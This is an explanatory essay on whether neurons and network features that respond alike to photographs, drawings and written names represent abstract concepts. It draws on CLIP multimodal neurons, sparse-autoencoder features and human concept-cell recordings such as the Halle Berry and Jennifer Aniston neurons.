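# Responding alike to photographs, drawings and written words as a test for abstract concepts

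## What does it mean for a unit to respond alike to a photograph, a drawing and a written word?

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, is an artificial neural network that matches images with text. One of its thousands of units becomes active for a photograph of a spider, a drawing of a spider or an image of only the word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares this unit to a neuron that other researchers had found in a human brain. That neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

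Many researchers infer from behaviour like this that the element stands for an abstract concept. They reason that a photograph of a spider, an ink drawing of one and the six printed letters of its name share a subject but have almost nothing in common as patterns of light, so an element that responds to all three and to nothing else must be responding to the subject. When OpenAI announced the spider result, it took the finding as a clue that abstraction may be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision. Neuroscientists make a firmer claim. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, describe concept cells as neurons in the human temporal lobe that respond to different pictures of one person or object and even to the written and spoken name. They conclude that such a cell represents a semantic concept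 regardless of how the stimuli look.

The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* argues that representing the meaning of a stimulus involves a high degree of invariance, because the neuron has to disregard the details of each particular image. This makes invariance a requirement for representing meaning. Inferring that a unit represents meaning because it is invariant requires the converse, that any unit with this invariance represents meaning. Another review, *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, does reason in that direction. It starts from neurons that respond to a person's picture, written name and synthesised spoken name, and takes the results to support the idea that these neurons' function is to represent meaning explicitly and abstractly.

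Goh and colleagues were more cautious about the neurons they had discovered. They worried that the term "concept neurons" would lead people to read too much into them, and preferred to think of them as the visual counterpart of topic features in a language model. A topic feature for cooking is active when a passage has to do with cooking, even if nobody in the passage is cooking.

### Selectivity and invariance

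A *unit* here is one element of a brain or a network whose response researchers can record. Examples are a neuron and a *feature*, which is a direction in a network's activations that researchers treat as a single element. A *rendering* is the form in which something is presented, such as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. A unit has *selectivity* for a thing if it responds to that thing and not to others, and *cross-rendering invariance* if it responds alike to all renderings of the thing.

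Neither property is worth much alone. The activations below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, for four units and six images.

| Unit | Spider, photo | Spider, drawing | "spider" | Apple, photo | Apple, drawing | "apple" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Selective and invariant |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | Invariant only |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Selective only |
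| D | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Neither |

Unit B responds alike to every spider only because it responds alike to everything, so it might just detect that an image is present. Unit C never fires for an apple, but it misses two of the three spiders and could be detecting a texture of legs and hair that occurs in photographs. Unit D detects writing. Only unit A passes. Let *a*(*c*, *r*) be a unit's activation when thing *c* appears in rendering *r*. Invariance requires *a*(spider, *r*) to be high and roughly constant as *r* varies. Selectivity requires the highest of those values to be well above *a*(*c*, *r*) for every other thing *c* in every rendering.

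Units in real brains can also be selective without responding to both a picture and the matching written word. Niediek and colleagues recorded 1,415 units in 17 people with epilepsy and found 314 that responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of these, just over a quarter, also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The researchers call all 314 units selective, but only the 86 "concept cells".

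In practice, both requirements are looser than the definitions suggest. A unit usually counts as responding "alike" if it responds clearly to both the picture and the name, and the two responses seldom have to be equally strong. Selectivity always depends on what the experimenter showed. Niediek and colleagues point out that any unit that stayed silent in their study might have qualified if they had shown its preferred subject. Unit A looks selective when the other stimuli are apples, but might look much less so if they were flies, cobwebs and scorpions. CLIP's spider unit also responds to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, so whether it counts as selective depends on whether Spider-Man is treated as part of the same subject.

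### Two senses of "abstract"

The word "abstract" has at least two meanings here. Hayes and Kraemer (2017), in *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts*, separate them with the examples of *dog* and *justice*. A mental representation of dogs can be abstract in that it summarises the features dogs usually have and corresponds to no particular dog. Justice is abstract because it has no tangible referent at all. (Finer divisions exist: *On abstraction* recounts six senses that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished.)

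The test concerns the kind of abstractness that *dog* has, and specifically whether a unit's response is independent of how the thing is rendered. A spider is concrete, but a unit can represent it abstractly by responding to it whether it is photographed, drawn or named. The test is hard to set up for justice. The word can be printed, but a photograph can only show something that brings justice to mind by convention or association, such as a courtroom or a statue with scales. A unit that responded to the courtroom, the statue and the word might represent justice, but it might instead represent courts.

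The two senses of "abstract" are easy to confuse, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use both in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They call the features "highly abstract" partly because many respond across languages and to both text and images. They also contrast features for famous people and places with features for "more abstract concepts" such as sarcasm. The first usage describes how a feature behaves, and the second describes what it is about. One of their best-known features responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is abstract in the rendering sense even though its subject is a physical object.

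### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. The training works on batches of *N* pairs at a time, with *N* set at 32,768. Within a batch the procedure computes the cosine similarity between every image list **u** and every text list **v**:

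cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Contrastive training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs, which number more than a billion in each batch. The only training signal is which text came with which image, without any list of categories or definition of a spider.

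To classify an image, a user writes out some candidate captions, for instance "A photo of a spider" and "A photo of an apple", and CLIP computes the similarity *s* between the image and each of them. A standard formula (the softmax) converts the similarities into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / τ)

CLIP multiplies the similarities by a number τ, which it learns in training. A larger τ gives the best match a higher probability. Radford and colleagues capped τ at 100, and at that value similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 become probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. So a small difference in similarity can produce a very confident answer. The probabilities also cover only the captions supplied, so one caption will rank highest even if none fits the image. With this method CLIP classified 76.2% of the images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object categories, without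 using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples.

The wording of a caption can shift the comparison towards the object in an image or towards the lettering. Adding "A photo of a" before the category name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and Radford and colleagues explain that the phrase helps specify that the text is about the content of the image. Putting the candidate word in quotation marks helped when the task was to recognise writing in an image.

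The "written word" in the spider example is text inside the image, so it reaches CLIP as pixels through the image encoder, as the photograph does. The text encoder handles only captions. Goh and colleagues analyse only the image side because CLIP is trained to match an image of a spider with the caption "spider", so agreement between the two would be unsurprising. Agreement between a spider and a picture of the word is more interesting because no one set out to teach the image encoder to read. It learned to read anyway, though unevenly. Radford and colleagues turned sentences from film reviews into images and fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's representation of them. The classifier judged whether a review was favourable with 80.5% accuracy, matching a basic method that receives the actual words. On house numbers photographed from the street, CLIP's accuracy was only 51%.

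The model may have learned to read because of how it was trained. A photograph of a spider and a photograph of a book with SPIDERS on the cover are both likely to have captions that mention spiders. Contrastive training then pushes both images towards similar captions, and so towards each other, while doing little to make the model distinguish a spider from a written mention of one.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

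Single neurons are not always the most useful units. Templeton and colleagues work from the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful things as directions in the space of activations, and that they pack in more of these directions than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. To find them, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set:

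**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **x** is the list of activations to be rewritten, **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction belonging to one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the input. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large total strength, and the second penalty drives most of the *f* values to zero. Templeton and colleagues' largest sparse autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given piece of text. The sum accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features may miss a sizeable share of what the model computes.

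The same method works on vision-language models such as CLIP. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that it can produce more than 100,000 features, too many to label by hand. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds such features into a CLIP model and names each one after the vocabulary words that activate it most. The images that most strongly activate its "dog" feature include realistic photographs, logos and written text.

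A unit can also respond alike to stranger renderings than photographs and drawings. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a feature in one of Anthropic's language models that is active on the eyes of a face made out of keyboard characters, on the eyes of a face written as drawing code, and on prose about eyes in several languages. The feature is inactive on an "@" by itself but responds once the preceding lines have drawn enough of a head for the "@" to be an eye. A feature can evidently respond alike to different renderings and still be sensitive to context.

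### Two positions on what the test establishes

One position, the *sufficiency view*, is that if a unit responds selectively to photographs of spiders, drawings of spiders and the word "spider", it stands for the abstract concept of a spider, and the brain or network that contains it has that concept.

The other position, the *authority view*, is that having a concept also requires knowing which cue is authoritative. An *authoritative cue* is the source of evidence that settles the question being asked when sources disagree. Suppose someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. The fruit settles what the object is, and the writing settles what the label reads. Appearance isn't always better evidence than writing. The label on a sealed tin is far better evidence of the contents than the look of the metal, until somebody opens the tin. On the authority view, a system that responds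 to apples and to the word "apple" but can't tell which cue is authoritative has learned what goes with apples, but not yet what makes something an apple.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children reliably judge that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk, even after it has come to look and behave like a cat. They treat birth, rather than appearance, as decisive. Even in a test without written words, responding alike to pictures of skunks would not show whether someone knew this.

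Defenders of the sufficiency view can fairly reply that being fooled by a label might be an ordinary mistake. People misapply concepts they plainly possess, and as the same encyclopedia stresses, what a thinker sorts under a concept can differ from what the concept correctly refers to. The strength of this reply depends partly on what a concept is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes several accounts, including one on which concepts are mental representations and another on which they are abilities. If concepts are abilities, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them. A unit that passes the test provides evidence of the ability to tell cats from non-cats, but little evidence of the ability to draw those inferences.

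People who hold the two views can also be arguing about different things, because the claim can be about a single unit or about the whole system. If a unit that fires for a spider and for the word "spider" signals that spiders are a topic of the image, as Goh and colleagues suggest, its response to the word on a jar of buttons is correct. The rest of the network could determine whether there is a spider in front of the camera by combining this unit's output with that of units that respond to lettering. Knowledge of which cue is authoritative would then belong to the system, and recordings from the one unit could not show whether the system has it.

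The usual test does not help decide between the views because it shows only one photograph, drawing or word at a time. Deciding between them requires a *cue conflict*, a stimulus in which two sources of evidence point to different answers, such as the apple with its paper label.

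## What did recordings from single neurons in people show?

Researchers can record single neurons in people only when surgeons have a medical reason to put electrodes in the brain. If drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy and other tests don't reveal where the seizures begin, surgeons may insert thin probes and wait a week or more for seizures to occur. Fine wires at the tips of the probes also pick up *spikes*, the electrical pulses that neurons fire. Many probes end in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that people need for remembering events. It includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

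In some of the experiments described here, a picture or word allowed two answers, and the recordings show which answer a unit's firing matched. None of the experiments put a misleading label on an object.

### From 993 units to eight

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients over 21 sessions. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in shuffled order. The researchers identified the pictures that had made at least one unit fire. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different views of the person, place, animal or object in each of those pictures, mixed with single views of other things. In 18 of the 21 sessions they also showed printed names. To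 keep their attention on the screen, patients pressed a key to report whether each picture contained a face.

A picture counted as eliciting a response if the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after it appeared was at least two and exceeded the unit's average baseline by five standard deviations. For a nearly silent neuron, the two-spike minimum was the stricter requirement. The study's best-known unit, which responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, had a baseline so low that five standard deviations above it came to only 0.82 spikes.

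To test for invariance, the researchers checked whether a unit's firing separated all the pictures of a person from the rest. They lowered a cut-off on the spike count step by step. At each step they noted the share of the person's pictures above the cut-off (hits) and the share of other pictures above it (false positives). Plotting hits against false positives gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. If *x* is the spike count for a randomly chosen picture of the person and *y* the count for a randomly chosen other picture, the area under the curve is

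area = P(*x* > *y*) + ½ P(*x* = *y*)

An area of 1 means that every picture of the person produced more spikes than any other picture, and 0.5 is the area expected by chance. The researchers also computed the area for 99 surrogate sets, each with the same number of randomly chosen pictures. They called a unit invariant only if its area for the person's pictures was larger than all 99 surrogate areas.

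This test compares a unit's responses with chance, so a unit can pass without responding to every picture of the person. Suppose three pictures of a person evoke 5, 4 and 0 spikes, and four other pictures evoke 0, 0, 0 and 1. The unit did not respond to one of the person's three pictures, yet the area under the ROC curve is still 9.5/12, or about 0.79. The areas for the units that qualified ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94.

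Of the 993 units, 343 were single neurons. The other 650 were *multi-units*, whose spikes came from several neurons that the researchers could not tell apart. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those passed the ROC test. Of the 51, 38 were invariant for a person and the rest for a landmark, an animal or a food. Only eight of the 132 responded selectively to an individual and also to the written name. This combination, which made the recordings famous, appeared in about 6% of responsive units and under 1% of all the units recorded.

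The result also depends on how the pictures are grouped. The Aniston unit responded to all seven photographs of her alone and scored an area of 1.00, but it did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt. The analysis counted those as pictures of something else, but they were misses if the unit simply represented Aniston. The study's supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a multi-unit from the same session that responded to the couple but not to Aniston alone.

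### Catwoman and the Sydney Opera House

The Halle Berry unit was a single neuron in the right hippocampus. It responded to photographs and a drawing of her, her printed name, and several pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a character she had recently played. It did not respond to images of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. The unit's firing depended on who was wearing the costume, which is a conspicuous cue but doesn't establish the wearer's identity. On the authority view, this is the kind of behaviour to look for.

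The evidence is thin, however. Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention the other Catwoman images in half a sentence, followed by "data not shown", so a reader can't tell how many images there were or how clearly the unit failed to respond to them. The mask in the film also leaves the lower half of Berry's face uncovered, which may have been enough to recognise her by. And the costume and its wearer don't strictly conflict, since the photograph shows both Halle Berry and Catwoman. The supplement reports another unit that responded preferentially to Catwoman and also to pictures of animals. Both units' responses make sense if the first responds to who the woman is and the second to what she is dressed as.

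In the second case, a multi-unit in the left hippocampus responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". When asked about the pictures, the patient identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers treated them as one landmark in the ROC analysis. The unit's firing matched what the patient believed the buildings were, although the patient was wrong about the Baha'i Temple.

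A multi-unit recording combines the activity of several neurons, so one neuron could have responded to the opera house and another to the temple. The supplement makes this less likely, because it describes a single neuron that responded to both buildings in a patient who did not distinguish them. Visual resemblance is harder to rule out. Something about the temple's appearance presumably misled the patient, and the same thing could have driven the neurons directly. But resemblance can't explain the response to the printed words, and the simplest account of all three responses is that they followed the patient's belief.

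The patient's mistake does little to undermine either view of concepts. On the sufficiency view, the patient misapplied the concept of the Sydney Opera House to the temple, and the unit fired whenever the patient applied that concept. On the authority view, it matters most what would have changed the patient's mind. A caption, a map or a guide's correction should each outweigh the look of the roof. If the unit had stopped firing for the temple once the patient learned what the building was, that would have shown that the firing follows corrected beliefs as well as first impressions.

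### How alike are the responses to a picture and a name?

Later work added the spoken name. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a 2013 paper on how single neurons represent things, cites two cases from a 2009 study by Quian Quiroga and others. In one, a hippocampal neuron fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. In the other, a neuron in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex did the same for Saddam Hussein.

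These early studies presented each stimulus only six times, so they could not establish whether a unit responded equally to different renderings of the same identity. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) used 30 presentations. Six patients saw three different pictures and the written name for each identity, and heard the name in a synthesised voice. Of 450 units, 35 responded, to 47 identities in total. For 36 of the 47 (77%), the unit tended to respond to the different pictures. Units responded significantly to the written name for 38% of the identities and to the spoken name for 45%. In only 28% of cases, the unit responded invariantly across pictures and also responded to both forms of the name.

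The researchers then took pairs of stimuli that had both made the same unit respond and tested whether the two responses differed in strength or latency, the delay before the response begins.

| Pair of stimuli for one identity | Pairs differing in strength | Pairs differing in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

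"Responding alike" therefore fairly describes how these units respond to different photographs of one person, but it describes their responses to a photograph and a name less accurately. Results from a statistical decoder were consistent with this for pictures. Using the spikes from a single trial, the decoder could distinguish a stimulus for the preferred identity from one for another identity in 33 of the 35 units, but it could identify which of the preferred pictures the patient was looking at in only seven.

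Rey and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference between neurons' responses to a picture and to a name is useful, because it could let someone remember whether they saw an event, heard about it or read about it. Deciding whether to trust the fruit or its label also requires keeping the two sources apart, though a system that does so could still trust the wrong one. A unit that responded identically to both would not preserve the information needed to tell them apart.

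In the same study, Rey and colleagues also used earlier data on 37 units that responded to more than one person. When a unit responded to pictures of two different people, the responses differed in strength in 14% of pairs. This was not statistically different from the 20% for two pictures of the same person, although latencies differed more often between different people. Since a unit can respond equally strongly to two people, similar responses alone can't establish that two stimuli have the same subject.

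### Ambiguous faces and pronouns

The Opera House case suggested that firing follows what the patient takes the picture to show, but it arose by accident. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2014) tested this deliberately with ten patients in *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They chose two people the patient knew, one for whom a unit fired and one for whom it did not, and blended their photographs in 120 small steps. They then picked three blends near the point where the patient's recognition switched from one person to the other. Before each blend, they showed one of the original photographs for one to four seconds. Looking at one face biases people towards seeing the other one next, so the same blend could look like either person on different trials.

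One hippocampal neuron responded to the actress Whoopi Goldberg but not to the singer Bob Marley. When the patient reported seeing Goldberg in blends of the two faces, the neuron fired 7.84 spikes per second on average, compared with 2.40 when he reported seeing Marley in the same images. A simple classifier predicted his answer from the firing on single trials 77% of the time. The classifier did better than chance for 23 of the 75 responses with enough trials to analyse. In a further analysis, the patient's decision accounted for the difference in firing, and the photograph shown beforehand had no significant effect.

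On average, the units fired about as much for blends that patients recognised as the preferred person as for that person's unaltered photograph. The researchers warn that too few trials or too much variation between neurons might hide a real difference, and in 10 of 52 cases the classifier could tell the blend from the original. The experiment is good evidence that many of these units reflect what a person thinks they are seeing. It can't show whether they reflect sound judgement, because no fact or cue settles whether a face that is part Goldberg and part Marley is really one or the other, so neither answer is wrong.

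Readers can match a pronoun to the wrong person. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 2024) analysed 307 hippocampal units from 49 sessions of a reading task. According to *Concept cells and pronouns* (Dolan, 2024), 22 patients first looked at pictures so that the researchers could find units that responded preferentially to a particular person. The patients then read pairs of sentences such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant. He ordered a drink." Afterwards, they answered a question about whom the pronoun meant.

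A unit that responded most strongly to Shrek fired at his name and again at "he". ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds* reports that the same unit did not respond to "she", or to "he" when the first sentence didn't mention Shrek. "He" could refer to half of the people a patient knows, so a fixed link between word and person can't explain the response. The patient has to work out who "he" is from the preceding sentence. Patients were also more likely to answer correctly on trials where the unit fired strongly at the pronoun.

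In this task grammar is the deciding cue, and the unit's activity depends on the patient having used it correctly. The recordings don't show whether the hippocampal unit helps work out who "he" is or receives the answer from language areas. One result hints that the unit's activity matters before the patient settles on an answer. In sentences with two male characters, such as Donald Trump and Shrek, the Shrek unit responded more strongly to the word "Shrek" on trials where the patient later chose him as the one meant by "he". But stronger attention to Shrek could have caused both the stronger response and the choice.

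### The same person in a different story, or under a different question

Context can determine whether a unit responds to a pronoun. Two recent studies tested whether it also changes a unit's response to a picture of its preferred person. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn four short stories, two about each of two people or places. In one, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 737 units, 33 responded to one of the people or places while patients were learning the stories, and only one of these responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person or place. During recall, none of the 22 units that the researchers could still analyse did so. A decoder using all the recorded units identified the person or place with 84% accuracy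 and the story with 46%, where chance was 50% for both.

Patients saw the same photograph of a person in both stories, which might have made the responses more uniform. The recall phase partly addresses this problem, because patients told the stories without seeing the photograph. The study also used only people and places that patients already knew, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold for people the patients had only recently met.

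Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, use "context" differently, to mean the question a person is trying to answer. Their 16 patients read a question such as "Bigger?", "Older?" or "Brighter?", then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that fitted best. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished between the pictures and 200 between the questions. Only 73 did both, and only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired during any picture if the question had been "Older?".

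The two questions in this experiment require patients to rely on different cues. They have to answer "Bigger?" from knowledge of the pictured object, since a photograph of a biscuit can fill as much of the screen as one of a train, but they can answer "Brighter?" from the image itself. The biscuit neuron fired equally for both questions, so its activity doesn't indicate which kind of evidence is relevant. Other neurons carry information about the question, and the brain apparently combines this with information about the picture by having both groups active together. This fits the suggestion that knowledge of which cue to rely on belongs to a system rather than to any one unit in it. However, the experiment does not show that the question neurons select evidence, and the pictures never contradicted a written word.

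### Concept, association or recall?

Quian Quiroga and several of his co-workers take the recordings as evidence of a code for concepts. A rival interpretation is that these neurons store associations. On this view, a neuron responds to both Halle Berry's face and her name because the patient has often encountered the two together, just as it might respond to two actors from the same series. Quian Quiroga and colleagues partly shared this view in their 2005 study, since they thought the invariant responses probably arise from experiencing different pictures and words in association with one individual.

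The main evidence for associations comes from units that respond to more than one person or thing. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, found 261 such units in 49 patients. They measured how closely two people or things are associated by how often web pages mention both, and checked this score against ratings from 12 of the patients. Pairs of pictures that the same unit responded to were more closely associated than other pairs, and neither visual similarity nor a shared broad category such as "actors" explained the difference. One unit responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives. Another responded to two of the researchers running the experiments but not to a third.

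In a May 2026 review, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to various photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name, as concept cells typically do. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren, who like Mr. T played an opponent in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. The neuron passes the test for Mr. T, but "Mr. T" is at best an incomplete description of what it responds to.

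Units that respond to a picture of a person respond to that person's written name much more often than to the person's close associates. De Falco and colleagues estimated that a unit responding to one picture has about a 4% chance of responding to a second, highly associated one, and about a 1% chance if the association is weak. For another picture of the same person, Rey and colleagues put the chance at 78%. They estimate that the written name activates around 40% of the neurons that a picture does, ten times the figure for a close associate. If the name were just one more associated item, the two figures should be about the same. An associationist can answer that few things go together as reliably as a face and its name. But the curve that De Falco and colleagues measured levels off at 4%, so stronger association between two different people does not seem to raise the figure towards 40%.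 The comparison is imperfect because a score based on web searches may be a poor measure of the link between a face and a name. Still, it favours the view that the name belongs to the same cluster as the pictures, though less securely than another picture would.

A third possibility is that the neuron codes for what Halle Berry looks like, and that reading her name makes the patient picture her. De Falco and colleagues argue against this explanation for the responses to associated pictures. Those responses began after 253 milliseconds on average, whereas in an earlier study neurons took 409 milliseconds to respond when patients recalled an image from a cue. They add that someone looking at about 100 pictures with no memory task is unlikely to keep recalling particular associates.

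Neither argument applies easily to names. Reading a person's name ordinarily makes the reader think of that person, with or without a memory task, and Rey and colleagues found that responses to names come later than responses to pictures. Slower reading could explain the delay, so it doesn't establish recall either. There is independent evidence that these neurons can respond late to things other than their preferred subject. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), patients compared pictures, and 33 of 61 concept neurons also responded, after a delay, to non-preferred pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that when patients learned to associate two unrelated items, the response to the new item was as fast as the response to the original one in only about half of the cases. Those cases suggest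 that the neuron's tuning had changed, while the other half could reflect recall.

The newest challenge comes from a recording study in which other researchers proposed "feature neurons", units that respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each stimulus only once, set a low threshold for a response and found latencies of 438 milliseconds, which are too long for visual processing. Visual similarity would also not explain the responses to written names.

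The readings make different predictions about an apple labelled "iPod". If a neuron that prefers apples follows the patient's judgement, as in the experiment with blended faces, it should fire as long as the patient takes the object for an apple. A neuron that prefers iPods might also fire, because reading the word made the patient think of one. If both fired, researchers could not tell from the firing alone what the patient thought the object was. They would have to ask the patient or find the neurons that determined that judgement.

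### Sampling and the "grandmother cell"

All this evidence comes from small numbers of people with severe epilepsy, and doctors place the electrodes according to clinical need alone. A typical session lasts half an hour and covers about 100 pictures. Researchers choose many of the pictures to suit the patient, because these neurons respond best to personally relevant things. The researchers then retest mainly the pictures that drew a response. This method finds selective neurons efficiently, but it is poorly suited to estimating how common they are.

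When one wire picks up several neurons, a neuron's response can be missed or can look less selective than it is. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal but produced only 1% of the spikes on its wire. Its response was invisible until software separated the neurons by the shapes of their spikes. Without the same step, the Aniston neuron would have looked less selective than it was. Its wire also picked up a neuron that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and according to the supplement, the two would have passed for one unit responding to both celebrities.

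The small number of pictures also limits any claim about what a neuron is for. If a neuron responded to only one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, a hundred pictures would be unlikely to include that one. Because the researchers keep finding effective pictures within minutes, Quian Quiroga and colleagues infer that each neuron probably responds to several things, most of which they never showed. For this reason, and because some units responded to two individuals, they deny having found "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each code for a single person or thing. *An extension of the localist representation theory* defends grandmother cells using the Winfrey neuron as evidence, but that neuron also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Rey and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of medial temporal neurons respond to any one familiar concept, which is a small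 share but far more than one cell.

Losing these neurons also does surprisingly little damage to concepts. Surgeons removed much of the patient H.M.'s medial temporal lobe on both sides. He could no longer form new memories of events, but he performed much like other people on tests of general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits that researchers later traced to damage outside the region. Arruda and Quian Quiroga, who review his case, therefore treat concept cells as building blocks for memories of events. They place the brain's main hub for knowledge about things like apples further forward, in the anterior temporal lobe, where few researchers have recorded single neurons.

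## Which units in artificial networks respond across renderings?

Most of the limits on recordings from people don't apply to artificial networks. Researchers can read every unit's activation, show a network hundreds of thousands of images instead of a hundred, and switch units off to see what changes. The claim that networks contain counterparts of concept cells goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Goh and colleagues published in March 2021, sixteen years after the report of the Halle Berry unit.

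Researchers examined the image encoders of several CLIP models and found multimodal neurons in all of them. Similar neurons appeared in an experimental version trained to predict the words of captions instead of matching whole captions to images, so contrastive training is not the only way to produce them, though both versions learned from images paired with text. By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1, an earlier image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to writing.

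Goh and colleagues suggest why learning from captions has this effect. The half of CLIP that processes captions tends to develop topic features, as language models generally do. For images and captions to match, either the caption half has to lose its topic features or the image half has to develop visual equivalents.

### Four ways to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. A second method tests the response to written names by turning English words into images and seeing which ones activate the neuron.

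The third method, *feature visualisation*, produces an image instead of searching for one. A program changes an image's pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation. If a neuron responds to several kinds of image, the result tends to show only one kind or a meaningless mixture. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process towards a chosen theme, such as faces or lettering. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the theme from activations in an earlier layer, and then searched for the image *x* that maximises

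*f*(*g*(*x*)) + **w** · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of earlier activations, *f* computes the neuron's activation from them, and **w** holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇*f* measures how strongly each earlier activation influences the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards signs of the theme only to the extent that they influence the neuron's activation.

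These three methods mostly show what activates a neuron most strongly. To cover its full range, the researchers divided the span from strongest inhibition to strongest activation into equal steps and drew the same number of images from each. Someone then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. This gives an estimate of P(category | activation), the probability that an image belongs to a category at a given level of activation.

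P(category | activation), the probability that an image shows a given thing when the neuron is active, is a good guide to selectivity. Invariance depends on the reverse, P(activation | category), the probability that the neuron is active when shown a picture of that thing. A neuron could score 90% on the first measure and still fail to respond to most drawings of its subject. Goh and colleagues point out that their charts don't show the second measure, because images of the subject that fail to activate the neuron can't be picked out from the huge number of images with activations near zero.

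The group also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the image encoder's final convolutional layer and judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Interpretable neurons need not respond across renderings, so the 76% does not estimate how many do. Some that the group found in CLIP respond to an art style, to the number of objects in an image, or to words that end in "-ing". An art-style neuron is nearly the opposite of a multimodal one, since it responds to how something is rendered rather than to what it is. Because such neurons exist near the end of the image encoder, the network has not discarded the difference between a spider and the printed word, even though one of its neurons responds to both.

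### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that activated neurons most. It responds to spiders, the word "spider", photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and spider-themed icons.

The CLIP neuron strongly resembles the Halle Berry neuron, but the two group different things together. The human neuron reportedly responded to the actress and not to the Catwoman costume. The CLIP neuron responds to spiders, Spider-Man, his secret identity Peter Parker, and the heroes and villains of half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. It represents something closer to "things to do with Spider-Man" than to any individual. A comparable test would show it someone else in the Spider-Man costume, or Peter Parker dressed as another hero, to see whether it responds to the costume or the identity.

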